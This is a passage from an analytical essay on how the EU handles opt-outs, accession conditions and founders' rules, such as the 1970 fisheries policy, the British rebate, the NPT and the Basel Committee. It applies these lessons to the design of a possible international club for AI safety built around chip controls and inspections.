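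The number of exemptions has also fallen for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. Schimmelfennig and Tekin counted 61 in force, the fewest since the eastern enlargement of 2004 and 2007. Britain had accounted for a seventh of active exemptions before it left in 2020, and no country had joined since 2013 to bring new ones. The EU has not become steadily looser over the longer term either. Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2020), in *Differentiated EU integration*, found that exemptions had grown in number, but no faster than members, policies and laws.

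Zeitzmann's *Towards an Ever More Differentiated Union?* lists the ways a country's absence can end. The absence may expire, a new government may take over, the country may change its mind, or it may leave the EU. Denmark's voters made the clearest change of mind in June 2022, when they ended the country's defence opt-out after almost thirty years. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had begun three months earlier. This was the first referendum to end a Danish opt-out. Voters had refused in 2015 to loosen the one on justice.

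A shock can therefore bring an outsider in, but an outsider's position can also harden while it stays out. The political scientists Malang and Schraff compared countries before and after every voluntary treaty opt-out between 1994 and 2018. After an opt-out, parties became more Eurosceptic on average and public support for further integration fell. New treaties can also deepen an old division. Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2023) argue in *Cascading opt-outs?* that treaties written in response to a crisis tend to repeat the existing pattern of opt-outs.

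### Coming back by another route

A state that refuses a policy may still take part in pieces of it. *Report on patterns of variation in DI* (Jachtenfuchs, Genschel and Migliorati, 2022) covers 81 EU agencies, funds and similar schemes in justice, defence and monetary policy since the early 1990s. Denmark, Ireland, Sweden and Britain had each stayed out of one or more of these policies. Together they had 181 chances to join a new scheme within a policy they had stayed out of, and they took 73 percent of them. Ireland took 89 percent, Britain 76, Denmark 65 and Sweden 57.

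EU states with opt-outs still joined some common schemes, in two ways. Sometimes the EU based a scheme on a part of the treaties that no state had opted out of. Denmark joined the European Defence Fund this way, despite its defence opt-out, because the fund rested on single-market rules. In other cases the state negotiated its own agreement with the EU, as Denmark did to use the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints.

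Whether this happens depends on who loses from the absence. The table gives an example that Jachtenfuchs and colleagues use for each combination.

| | Outsider loses a lot | Outsider loses little |
|---|---|---|
| **Members lose a lot** | Both sides help: Britain, Denmark and Sweden lent money to rescue Ireland in 2010 | Members want the outsider, which refuses: the euro |
| **Members lose little** | Outsider returns on the members' terms: Denmark in Schengen | Each goes its own way: Danish defence before 2022 |

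Denmark's experience in Schengen shows how weak an outsider's position can be. Denmark has no vote on new Schengen laws, but it formally has six months to decide whether to adopt each one. It has adopted all of them, because it could lose its place in the area if it refused. Britain and Ireland wanted full membership of Frontex, the EU's border agency, while keeping their own border controls. The Council refused, and they ended up helping to pay for some of Frontex's activities without a vote.

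The 73 percent figure overstates how much the outsiders wanted to return. It includes the emergency loan fund of 2010, which Britain opposed in principle but had to guarantee because other governments outvoted it. It also counts a Danish contribution to a civilian mission as a return to defence policy, although Denmark sent no soldiers on EU operations. *Differentiated integration as symbolic politics?* (Genschel, Jachtenfuchs and Migliorati, 2023) concludes that re-entry by other means may matter more than formal exclusion. That conclusion fits Ireland and police cooperation better than it fits the euro.

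A state that rejects an AI treaty might likewise share incident reports or adopt the club's tests. That would help much less if the state did not accept the most important duty, such as a limit on training. A club of American allies facing China would probably start in the top right-hand cell, where the members lose a lot from the outsider's absence and the outsider loses little.

### Inner groups in 2025 and 2026

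Europe's recent crises produced fewer inner groups of states than one might expect. Schimmelfennig (2022), in *Differentiated integration has been of limited use in the EU's polycrisis*, attributes this to the nature of the problems. In the 2015 refugee crisis, for instance, governments argued about who should take in asylum seekers. An inner group of willing countries would have taken in more people while the unwilling took none. Going ahead without reluctant states does not help much when the others need those states to contribute.

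The EU's loan to Ukraine shows when enhanced cooperation can help. The EU wanted to lend €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, about €60 billion of it for military support. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia objected, and in January 2026 the Council authorised the other 24 members to use enhanced cooperation to proceed without them. The three benefit if Ukraine holds off Russia, but they pay nothing towards the loan. The 24 went ahead because they valued the result and the three account for less than 5 percent of the EU's economy.

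Even then, the 24 could not act entirely alone, because the loan also needed a change to the EU's long-term budget. Such changes require unanimity, and Hungary held this one up until April 2026. An inner group that relies on a larger group's institutions may still need the larger group's consent to use them.

The E6 is much looser. Germany convened it with France in January 2026 and invited Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. The six finance ministers met by video to discuss defence spending, capital markets, the euro and supplies of critical raw materials. Their countries produce roughly 70 percent of the EU's output, so an agreement among them would matter, but they have no treaty and no power to bind one another. German officials have said others might join later. Critics worry that the E6 could sideline members outside the group that want closer integration.

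In *Without Treaty change, we need more treaties*, Möller, Zuleeg and Emmanouilidis (2026) see no prospect of reforming the EU's own treaties in the foreseeable future, because that requires unanimity. They propose new treaties among willing states, with common decision-making and joint financing, that would stay open to any country meeting the criteria, inside or outside the EU. Their precedent is Schengen, which had the advantage that members could withhold a benefit from outsiders. Defence, one of the areas they name, is harder because deterring Russia also protects neighbours that have not contributed.

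Fabbrini and colleagues want to revive the Defence Community. They argue that the four ratifications of the 1950s still count, so France and Italy could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it now. Members of both houses of Italy's parliament have introduced bills to ratify it. On Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Robert Schütze replies that the treaty has been dead since 1954, when all six governments replaced it with the Western European Union, and that it would conflict with current EU law.

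There is also a political difficulty, which Fabbrini and colleagues acknowledge. The founders of 1952 are no longer the obvious ones, because they do not include Poland and the Baltic states, which spend the largest shares of their income on defence and know Russia best. Other European states can join the treaty, but only if every existing member agrees.

### The failures that left no record

The European record probably makes starting small look more successful than it has been, because clubs that exist, such as Schengen, are easier to remember than proposals that were dropped. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig point out that researchers have mostly started with inner groups that formed, and know much less about cases in which similar conditions produced none. An idea that a few ministers discussed and dropped leaves no membership list. The transaction tax is on record only because it reached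 a formal vote.

Every group that grew also had a larger institution behind it. After Schengen's five founders, 24 more states joined. Eight were EU members that chose to sign before Schengen became EU law, and four were non-members that negotiated entry. The other 12 had to accept it as part of joining the EU, though most were eager to join anyway, and Romania and Bulgaria waited well over a decade for admission. The obligation seems to have mattered more for the euro, since no state with a free choice joined after the start.

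EU members also share a court that can rule against them and a market that is hard for any of them to leave, and their ministers meet every few weeks on other business. A government that refuses one policy will soon need its partners' votes on another. The United States and its allies have some of these ties through NATO and trade, but no common court. The United States and China trade a great deal but have almost none of the other ties.

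These advantages did not save the transaction tax, and the Defence Community failed although the same six governments had just founded a successful club. Both asked members to accept burdens that some came to think outweighed the benefits. An AI club would face the same problem without the EU's advantages. To attract outsiders as the EU attracted applicants, it would have to tie its safety rules to something they already want, as the EU tied Schengen and the euro to its market.

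## Conditions for entry: what they change and when they stop working

The EU has set detailed conditions for entry since the 1990s. Researchers have followed about twenty countries through the process, including some that stopped respecting the conditions after joining.

### How a country joins the EU

In June 1993, EU leaders met in Copenhagen and agreed on conditions for admitting former communist countries. A candidate must have stable institutions that protect democracy, the rule of law, human rights and minorities. Its market economy must be able to withstand competition from other members. It must also take on the obligations of membership, chiefly by adopting the acquis, the body of existing EU law. The leaders added that the EU must be able to absorb new members, which candidates cannot control.

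Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin put the acquis, the EU's body of law, at 170,000 pages in *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*. Negotiators divide it into chapters on subjects such as public procurement and the environment, and since 2020 they have grouped the chapters into six clusters. Candidates can bargain over how soon they must apply a law, but rarely over its content. The European Commission checks their progress and recommends when to open a cluster or close a chapter.

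Every EU member government must agree to each step of a candidate's accession. The steps include granting candidate status, beginning talks, opening six clusters, closing 33 chapters and signing the accession treaty, so a single government has more than forty chances to stop a candidate. Every member state must then ratify the treaty.

### When a government complies

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by conditionality*, used case studies of many countries and policies to explain when candidates adopt EU rules. In their external incentives model, a government compares the reward with the cost of complying at home, and a distant or doubtful reward counts for less. They describe the model in words, but we can write it as an inequality. A government complies if

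(p − q) × d^t × B > C

Here B is what the reward is worth to the government and C is what the government loses by complying. The reward is t years away, and each year of waiting multiplies its value by d. The EU grants the reward with probability p if the government complies and with probability q if it does not.

Suppose a government values membership at 100, but to get it must create an independent anti-corruption prosecutor and lose patronage worth 20. Entry is five years away and each year's wait takes 10 percent off its value, so membership is worth 59 today. If p is 90 percent and q is 10 percent, complying gains the government 80 percent of that, or 47. This is more than the 20 it would lose, so it creates the prosecutor.

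| Case | Gain from complying | Cost | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 47 | 20 | Yes |
| Entry is 15 years away | 16 | 20 | No |
| Another member may veto entry anyway (p = 40%) | 18 | 20 | No |
| The EU will probably admit it anyway (q = 60%) | 18 | 20 | No |
| The prosecutor threatens the government's hold on power | 47 | 60 | No |
| The same threat, with entry one year away | 72 | 60 | Yes |

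A doubtful promise of admission weakens conditions for entry as much as a doubtful threat of exclusion does, and a club can find it hard to make both believable. If the club has little need for a candidate, the candidate will believe that the club might exclude it, but may also doubt that the club will ever admit it.

Vague conditions also weaken the incentive to comply, because a government may make the required changes and still be refused entry. The incentive is weaker too when a rival offers similar rewards on easier terms.

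### What the evidence shows before entry

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) report in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* that the central and eastern European candidates copied EU rules selectively before the EU offered them membership. After the offer, the conditions for joining became the main reason they adopted the rules. For ordinary policy, the credibility and clarity of the conditions mattered most. For democracy and human rights, how much power the government would lose by complying also mattered.

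Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) found a similar pattern across a wider group of 36 countries near the EU between 1988 and 2004. The EU's conditions had a strong effect on democracy when it offered membership, but not reliably when it offered lesser rewards such as partnership agreements.

However, a country with a strong democratic movement is more likely both to reform and to receive an offer from the EU. Slovakia shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the offer from that of domestic politics. In 1997 the EU left it out of the first round of entry talks because its government, under Vladimír Mečiar, failed to meet the democratic conditions. Mečiar lost power after the 1998 election, and Slovakia caught up and joined with the others in 2004. Vachudova (2001) credits the attraction of membership and the EU's explicit conditions with helping to change politics in such countries in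 the later 1990s. Haughton uses Slovakia to argue that the EU had limited power to transform candidates, although it did secure specific changes. Hughes (2004) also questions the assumption that the EU's greater power led directly to the policies it wanted.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from individual countries, where the timing of events is hard to explain otherwise. In March 2005, the EU postponed Croatia's entry talks because Croatia was not doing enough to help a UN tribunal find Ante Gotovina, a general the tribunal had indicted. The talks began that October, after the tribunal's prosecutor reported that Croatia was cooperating fully. In 2011, the EU told Serbia that it could not advance without talking to Kosovo, whose independence Serbia rejects. Serbia complied, and the Commission soon recommended it for candidate status. Both governments took politically very difficult steps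 for a reward that was close, as in the last row of the table.

Reform weakened where EU membership became less likely. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that average democracy scores in the Western Balkans and Turkey rose until 2009, stalled, and then fell from 2013. These countries were poorer than the earlier candidates, and several had recently been at war, so compliance was harder for them. Their governments also had less reason to expect admission. In a 2015 survey, 51 percent of EU citizens opposed further enlargement.

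### What happens after entry

Once a country has joined, the EU can only punish it, so compliance depends on whether the penalty, weighted by the chance of suffering it, outweighs the burden of complying. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier therefore expected the new members' compliance to worsen after 2004.

The new members kept complying with most EU law after they joined. Between 2008 and 2015, most of them received fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than most of the old members, with Poland the main exception. Studies of how they applied EU directives also found no general gap between the laws they passed and what they did in practice, though some researchers had suspected one. One likely reason is that the Commission can take a government to the EU's court, which can impose fines, without the other governments' permission. The new members had also built offices to apply EU law while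 they were still candidates, and the states that built better ones performed better later.

Democracy was different. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary weakened the courts, the media and other checks on its power, and Poland's government took control of much of the judiciary after 2015. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, governments can suspend a member's voting rights only if all the others first agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. Hungary and Poland protected each other, so there was almost no chance that either would lose its voting rights.

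The EU had more influence where Hungary had also broken an ordinary law. In 2012 the EU's court ruled that forcing judges to retire early was age discrimination. Hungary changed the rule, but it compensated most of the judges instead of reinstating them, so the government kept its new appointees.

Governments then turned to withholding money. A regulation in force since 2021 lets them suspend EU funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget, and this takes only a qualified majority (55 percent of states with 65 percent of the population). *Conditionality as an Instrument of European Governance* (Becker, 2025) describes how such conditions, once a tool of foreign policy, became a way to govern the EU's own members. Hungary and Poland initially held up the EU's budget in protest, and leaders agreed to wait for a court ruling before using the regulation.

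In December 2022, EU governments suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary, and the Commission held back other funds under separate rules. Hungary passed some judicial reforms, and in December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion, the day before a summit at which Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had threatened to block EU entry talks with Ukraine. Orbán left the room and the other leaders approved the talks. The Commission denied any connection, but a veto clearly gives a member bargaining power.

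Poland's government also made only partial changes while the EU withheld its recovery money. The Commission cleared up to €137 billion for Poland in early 2024, after voters had replaced that government. Neither country restored independent courts while the politicians who had weakened them remained in office, as the model predicts when a government's power depends on breaking the rules. The withheld money may still have helped, since the opposition in both countries could campaign on recovering it, but the effect on votes is hard to measure.

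### Admission before the work was finished

Romania and Bulgaria joined the EU in 2007 with serious corruption and weak courts. To keep checking them, the EU created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, under which the Commission reported regularly on four goals for Romania and six for Bulgaria. The reports carried no automatic penalty. Romanian prosecutors won the conviction of a former prime minister, but Romanian governments tried to weaken legal checks on politicians in 2012 and again in 2017. They partly backed down after pressure from Brussels and, in 2017, huge protests. The Commission closed the mechanism in 2023.

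The most valuable thing the EU still had to offer Bulgaria and Romania was Schengen membership. In 2011 the European Parliament accepted that both met the technical conditions, which concern border control and police cooperation. The Netherlands objected because of corruption, and years later Austria objected because of irregular migration. Both countries became full members only in January 2025. Croatia, which joined the EU six years after them, had entered Schengen two years earlier.

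Withholding Schengen membership from Romania and Bulgaria gave the other members some leverage, but governments kept adding conditions after the two countries had met the official ones. In the model, this lowers p for every later candidate that notices.

Greece's entry to the euro shows a different weakness, which is that a condition that looks clear can fail when no one can audit the figures. A country adopting the euro was supposed to have a budget deficit of no more than 3 percent of national income. Greece reported a deficit below 2 percent for 1999 and joined in 2001. In 2004 the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, revised the 1999 figure to 3.4 percent. Eurostat had relied on national accounts that it had no power to audit. Governments gave it stronger powers only in 2010, after a new Greek government had revealed that the country's deficit was several times larger than forecast.

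By then, the other members could not undo their decision. The political scientist Christina Davis points out in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) that Greece could have voted to leave the EU, but the other members could not have voted it out. They regained leverage by lending Greece money in instalments and reviewing its policies before each payment. Greece made deep cuts to get the loans, while its economy shrank by about a quarter.

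Gray and colleagues argue that such misjudgments are common. In their simulations, members vote for applicants they expect to move decisions their way, and they are more likely to misjudge applicants very different from themselves. One badly judged admission can then lead to others, because the new member supports applicants like itself. Their example is Mercosur, a South American trade bloc that began with a free-market programme and later admitted Venezuela, partly for its oil. A former Brazilian foreign minister said the members had wrongly thought they could influence Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez.

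### One member's veto

Macedonia was among the keenest reformers in the Western Balkans when it became a candidate for EU membership in 2005. From 2009 the European Commission repeatedly recommended opening talks, but Greece refused because it objected to the country's name, which is also the name of a Greek region. Reform slowed, and in 2015 leaked recordings exposed widespread abuse of power by the government.

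North Macedonia took its current name in 2019 to satisfy Greece. France then blocked its EU accession talks because it wanted to change the accession process, and Bulgaria blocked them over the origins of the Macedonian language and nation. Talks formally began in 2022, but on condition that North Macedonia recognise its Bulgarian minority in its constitution. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) reports that the country had still not done so in November 2026, almost 21 years after becoming a candidate.

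Turkey's case is less clear. Reforms helped it win entry talks in 2005, but Cyprus and France blocked many chapters of the talks, and most EU voters opposed its membership whatever it did. Its democracy has since declined steeply. The vetoes explain only part of this decline, because Turkey had refused to open its ports to Cyprus despite agreeing to, and its government had its own reasons to concentrate power.

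### Ukraine and partial membership

Ukraine applied in February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, and became a candidate that June. Talks formally opened in 2024, but Orbán's government blocked further progress. The Brussels Times' *EU Enlargement*, which covers the Commission's 2025 review, reports that every other member wanted to open the first cluster. Officials proposed continuing in technical working groups so Ukraine could prepare without a formal decision. Eunews observed that Ukraine and Moldova were passing reforms without knowing whether the talks would proceed.

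Ukraine's behaviour in that period partly supports the model. In July 2025 Ukraine stripped its anti-corruption agencies of their independence, then restored it nine days later. The EU had objected, but Ukrainians had also protested.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are ready to open Clusters 2 and 3* (2026) reports that Hungary dropped its reluctance in October. By the middle of that month, Ukraine had opened four clusters, which contain 24 of the 33 chapters. The Commission considers it ready to open the other two, one on the environment and transport and one on agriculture. In November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brussels withholds Ukraine accession date* (2026) reported that both were still blocked and that Hungary was again among the obstacles. As of early December, according to The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026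 of EU accession is here* (2026), members might open more chapters before the end of the year.

Entry remains distant. The New Voice of Ukraine, citing Politico, describes a draft plan under which Ukraine could close seven negotiating chapters in 2027 and Moldova more than twenty, but which gives Ukraine no entry date. Montenegro, which has provisionally closed 21 chapters, expects to sign its accession treaty in June 2027.

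Because candidates wait so long to join, the EU has been looking for benefits it can offer earlier. *Єврокомісія пропонує «поступову інтеграцію» кандидатів у єдиний ринок ЄС* (h.ua, 2026) describes the Commission's draft plan for "gradual integration", which would give candidates barrier-free trade and access to research programmes before they join. The EU could suspend these benefits if a candidate's democracy declined. Candidates that wanted access to sensitive sectors, including AI and semiconductors, would have to screen foreign investment, enforce strict export controls and keep critical technology from hostile states, which in the draft include Russia and China.

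In the model, earlier rewards reduce t, and a benefit that the EU can withdraw still gives a candidate a reason to comply after receiving it. But a candidate that already trades freely with the EU has less to gain from full membership, so the hardest reforms, which usually come last, may become harder to obtain.

In 2026, officials also discussed letting Ukraine join first and receive voting rights and funds only as it met the conditions. That would give Ukraine the political security of membership while it is under attack. It would also repeat the risk the EU took with Romania and Bulgaria, unless the other members could withhold the remaining rights without each having a veto over their release.

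### Friends first

The EU's long list of conditions is unusual. Davis reviewed the founding charters of international organisations and found that many are vague about who may join. Founders usually sign without any review, and later applicants negotiate without formal guidelines. Davis argues that governments choose not to write precise criteria because they want to reward friends and exclude rivals.

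Turkey was a founding member of the OECD in 1961, and Mexico joined in 1994 before it was either rich or fully democratic, despite the organisation's reputation as a club of rich democracies. Russia began seeking membership in the 1990s, and the OECD ended Russia's application after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Poland joined the GATT in 1967 under a communist government, when Western states hoped to loosen its ties to Moscow. In statistical work, some of it with Tyler Pratt and Meredith Wilf, Davis finds that geopolitical alignment strongly predicts which states belong to economic organisations. States outside the founders' alliances can often still join, but later and on harder terms.

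Few international organizations have charters that let members expel a state for breaking the rules. The Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, expelled South Africa over apartheid, although it had no rule allowing expulsion and South Africa had not broken any postal rules.

Alignment explains only part of the EU's case. Among the Western Balkan countries, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that the EU had largely rewarded the better performers first. Ukraine's candidacy owes much to the invasion, but four years later the Commission still requires it to meet conditions on its courts. Ukraine seems to have become a candidate for political reasons, while the conditions affect how quickly it advances.

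An AI club led by the United States would face strong pressure to admit friendly states with weak oversight and to keep out unfriendly ones that met the criteria. If safety depends on the least careful member, admitting a lax ally with large data centres and giving it access to the club's chips could do more harm than admitting a careful rival.

### What an AI club would need

Entry conditions should be ones that inspectors can check. A condition such as "adequate oversight of AI developers" is vague enough that members could admit a state that falls short or invent reasons to reject one that qualifies. Requiring a register of large chip clusters and advance notice of training runs above a stated size would leave much less room for either. But even numerical conditions can fail if candidates supply their own figures. Greece qualified for the euro with deficit figures that were later revised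 above the limit. Inspectors would therefore need access to data centres and chip records before admission, when a candidate has the most reason to allow it.

The club should also release its benefits gradually. In the earlier free-riding example, a state gained 7 a year by abandoning its restraint. If the club offers that state chips worth 50 and delivers them all at entry, the state can start cheating the next day and lose nothing. If the club instead delivers chips worth 10 each year and withholds one year's supply from any member it catches, cheating is unprofitable only when the chance of being caught is above 70 percent. Withholding three years' supply lowers that threshold to about 23 percent. Access to computing power in other members' data centres would be a better reward than chips, because the club could switch it off.

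Inspections therefore have to continue for as long as the rules apply, and a finding of a violation has to lead to penalties without a unanimous vote. The EU's record suggests that fines, with an independent body that can start cases, work better than a severe sanction that the offender's allies can block.

Finally, no single member should be able to block an admission over an unrelated dispute. The club could accept its inspectors' finding that a candidate qualifies unless two-thirds of the members reject it. Governments that value discretion as much as Davis describes would resist this, and the United States would be unlikely to give up its veto over China's entry. They might accept a weaker rule that let members object only on listed grounds and within a fixed time. Such a rule would at least have made Bulgaria's objection to North Macedonia harder to sustain.

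Even a well-designed procedure relies on the candidate needing the club more than the club needs the candidate. When Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier were writing, the EU accounted for almost 75 percent of the Western Balkans' trade, while the region supplied about 1 percent of the EU's imports. A chip-importing country without its own AI industry would be similarly dependent on a club of the United States and its allies, but China would not.

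## Rules written by the founders, and whether latecomers can change them

A state that joins a club after its founding accepts rules it had no vote on. The founders wrote those rules to suit themselves, and the new member can change them only with the consent of governments that like them as they are. How long the founders keep this control depends on the voting rule. Suppose six founders always vote together and each member has one vote. The founders can block a change until the club has 13 members if it takes a simple majority, or until it has 18 if it takes two-thirds. If a change takes unanimity, any one of them can block it indefinitely.

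Unanimity can also preserve rules that no longer suit most members. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) compared the European Community, the EU's forerunner, with Germany's federal system. Scharpf argued that when governments make common decisions themselves and must all agree, they will systematically produce worse policies than they could have, unless they try to solve problems together instead of bargaining. The old policy stays in force until they agree to change it, so a government that benefits from it can demand large concessions for giving it up.

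### Joining does not prove that a state has gained

Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that a government may join a club voluntarily even though it expects to be worse off than before the club existed. Most theories of cooperation assume that it expects to be better off. Some founders have what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, meaning that they gain by acting together even if others stay out. When they do so, they end the arrangement that the others preferred, and an outsider then has to choose between joining and being left behind.

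Suppose a country earns 100 a year from selling to two neighbours. The neighbours form a customs union, and the country's earnings fall to 70. It would earn 85 as a member, so it joins. Joining is a free and sensible choice, but the country still earns 15 less than it did before the union formed.

Gruber's main cases were the North American Free Trade Agreement and the European Monetary System, the exchange-rate scheme that preceded the euro. Gruber argues that Mexico sought a trade deal largely because the United States and Canada had already made one without it. Norway's application to the European Community looks similar. Allers writes in *Attacking the Sacred Cow* (2010) that the Norwegian government was quite content with EFTA, the looser club it had helped to found. It applied mainly because Britain and Denmark were applying, and their entry would have put important customers behind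 the Community's tariffs.

The argument is hard to test because nobody can observe what a member would have earned if the club had never formed. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber's insights into why states join international institutions but disagreed with him about why those institutions have multiplied. An AI club would be even harder to assess because it could make outsiders both poorer and safer. A country that buys chips freely today would lose if a club began to ration them, but would gain if the club's rules prevented a disaster. We could not tell from its decision to sign the treaty whether the gain was larger than the loss.

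### The fishing rule of 1970

French imports of fish more than doubled between 1957 and 1962, and France asked the Community for a common policy to help its fishing industry. In 1968 the Commission proposed market rules, money for modernising fleets, and equal access, which meant that boats from any member state could fish in the coastal waters of all the others. According to Geary, in *Ireland's EEC Enlargement Negotiations and the Common Fisheries Policy, 1970-1972*, Germany and the Netherlands insisted on equal access and France wanted the money. The six governments agreed to both on 30 June 1970, the same day they opened entry talks with Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway.

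The four applicants would account for about 60 percent of the enlarged Community's fisheries, and they had lobbied for a say in the policy. The German minister suggested taking Norway's interests into account. The Dutch delegation replied that the Community could not stand still while it waited for new members. Applicants had to accept all existing Community law, and Geary finds that the Commission and France wanted the fishing policy in force early enough to be included. Ministers adopted the regulation in October, and it took effect in February 1971, before the detailed talks on fish had begun. The six told the applicants that they would deal with any difficulties through temporary measures, not by amending the rules.

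The four countries had applied in 1967, and the ministers settled only an outline of the regulation on the opening day. Some British campaigners have since simplified the story. *Brexit Reflection*, from the group Fishing for Leave, dates the regulation to hours before the four countries applied.

The six made concessions in stages. In October 1970 the agriculture commissioner, Sicco Mansholt, expected a five-year transition with a protected strip of three miles for local fishermen. By June 1971 the Commission was offering six miles for up to ten years. That November it added 12-mile limits for more of the British coast and a clause requiring a review.

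Ireland wanted more than a longer transition, and proposed keeping the existing national limits until the enlarged Community, with the newcomers voting, could write a new policy. A senior Commission official rejected the idea because the first policy had taken about a decade to agree and nobody could be sure of negotiating another. Britain backed the Irish plan for a while, then lost interest as its own terms improved. Denmark liked most of the policy and mainly wanted exceptions for Greenland and the Faroe Islands. Norway expected to do better alone and stayed away from a joint meeting in July 1971. Geary thinks if the four had held together, they might have got the policy postponed until after the talks.

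The EEC's *Outcome of the negotiations with the applicant countries* (1972) sets out the final terms. Until 31 December 1982, any member could reserve the waters within six miles of its coast for boats that traditionally fished there from local ports. The limit was 12 miles on certain coasts, including nearly all of Norway's. Brittany's coast was also included, so France used the newcomers' exemption to protect its own fishermen. Before the exemption ended, the Commission would report on fish stocks and coastal communities, and ministers would decide what came next. If they failed to decide, equal access would apply up to the beaches.

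### Norway's No and Britain's long grievance

Norway's fisheries minister resigned two days before the government signed the accession treaty, because Norway had no legally binding guarantee for the years after 1982. In September 1972, 53.5 percent of voters rejected membership. *Norway* (1973), a study of the referendum, found that the Yes vote was 20.8 percent in thinly populated fishing districts, 34.5 percent in other thinly populated districts and 56.6 percent in urban and suburban ones.

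Fishing was only part of the reason Norway rejected membership. Most voters had been against joining throughout the debate, and farmers and urban radicals campaigned against it too. But Allers counts the outcome of the talks, and the way the six reached it, among the causes, because they seemed to confirm that a small state could not defend even its most vital interests. Norway could also stay out without losing access to the market. According to CVCE's *Norway's refusal*, it signed a free-trade agreement on industrial goods with the Community in May 1973. The founders' go-it-alone power over Norway was therefore weaker than the applications of the 1960s suggested.

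British fishermen were slower to object. Fishing News' *1973 was a momentous year for the British fishing industry* reports that the magazine's first issue after Britain joined gave the event a single paragraph. The rule mattered more after Iceland shut British trawlers out of its waters in 1976 and the Community's members extended their fishing limits to 200 miles in January 1977. The applicants had bargained over a 12-mile strip, but equal access now covered a far larger area. By then Britain shared responsibility for the rule, because in 1976 the nine members had replaced the original regulation with one that kept equal access, as FAOLEX's *Council Regulation (EEC) No. 101/76* records.

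The exemption ran out at the end of 1982 while Denmark was still holding out for larger catches. In January 1983 a Danish trawler owner, Kent Kirk, fished inside Britain's 12-mile limit to test the law, and a British court fined him. Later that month, ministers agreed on national catch quotas and a 12-mile exemption for ten years. The European Court of Justice then ruled that Britain could not punish Kirk under an exemption that ministers had renewed only after he had fished there. Members have kept renewing the exemption, which began as a temporary measure and has lasted for half a century.

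Fishing gave the Leave campaign in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership a vivid example of rules that others had written, though it produces only about 0.1 percent of Britain's national income and can't have decided the vote by itself. It was also among the last disputes that negotiators settled in the trade deal of December 2020, which moved a quarter of the EU's catch in British waters, by value, to British boats over five and a half years. In 2025 Britain agreed to let EU boats keep their access until 2038, so leaving the EU did not quickly undo its founders' rule.

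### The budget and the rebate

Britain also inherited the Community's farm policy and the rules for funding it. France would not open entry talks until the six had settled how to finance farm support. In April 1970 they agreed that the Community would keep the duties on imports, including imported food, and a share of each country's value-added tax (VAT). Because Britain bought a lot of food from outside the Community and had a small farming sector, it would pay in a great deal and get little back.

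In 1975 Britain obtained a formula for refunds, but it paid nothing, and from 1980 Britain received temporary refunds. Britain gained more leverage when farm spending used up almost all of the Community's revenue, because members could raise the ceiling on VAT payments only by unanimous agreement. At Fontainebleau in June 1984, Margaret Thatcher agreed to raise the ceiling from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. In return, Britain got back 66 percent of the gap between its VAT payments and what the Community spent in Britain.

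Other governments resented the rebate, but removing it required unanimity, so Britain could veto the change and kept most of the rebate until it left the EU. The rebate compensated Britain but left in place the system of duties and VAT payments, which the other members wanted to keep.

### Who counts as a nuclear power

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and five states qualify. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before joining in 1991. To change the date, a majority of the parties would have to approve an amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. The amendment would then apply only to states that ratified it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

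The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it permanently or for a fixed time. This gave the non-nuclear states a chance to demand faster disarmament in 1995. They accepted a permanent extension in return for a list of disarmament principles, stronger reviews and a resolution on the Middle East, none of which they could legally enforce. Reviews still take place every five years, but the treaty stays in force whatever their outcome, and the 2015 and 2022 reviews ended without an agreed text.

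The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, has also kept India outside. Seven states started it in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. It now has 48 members and admits new ones by consensus. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its ban on selling to countries that do not accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India in turn put its civilian reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test. It applied for membership in 2016, but China has objected that India is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India can therefore buy from the members but has no vote on their rules. If it were admitted, it could use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out.

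### Banking rules that spread before the club did

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision began in 1974 as a group of officials from a dozen rich countries. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The United States and Britain had first agreed on a common standard. Foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York and London had to worry about meeting it, and Japan, whose banks held less capital, soon reached an agreement with them. This was a clear use of go-it-alone power. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the committee's standard, although most had no part in writing it and the committee had no legal power to impose it.

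The Basel Accord's risk weights favoured members of the OECD, to which all the founders belonged. A bank that lent $100 million in foreign currency to Turkey's government needed no capital against the loan, because Turkey was an OECD member. A similar loan to Singapore, a much safer borrower, required $8 million. The Basel Committee dropped this distinction in 2004, when Japan was still its only Asian member.

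In 2009 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision grew from 13 members to 27, adding Brazil, China, India and others. The financial crisis had started in the banks of its founding members, which made it hard to justify excluding the large emerging economies. The committee has no treaty, so its members could admit the newcomers within months, without any parliament's approval. Its 2010 rules kept the 8 percent minimum for bank capital and added further requirements.

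### Why founders make rules hard to change

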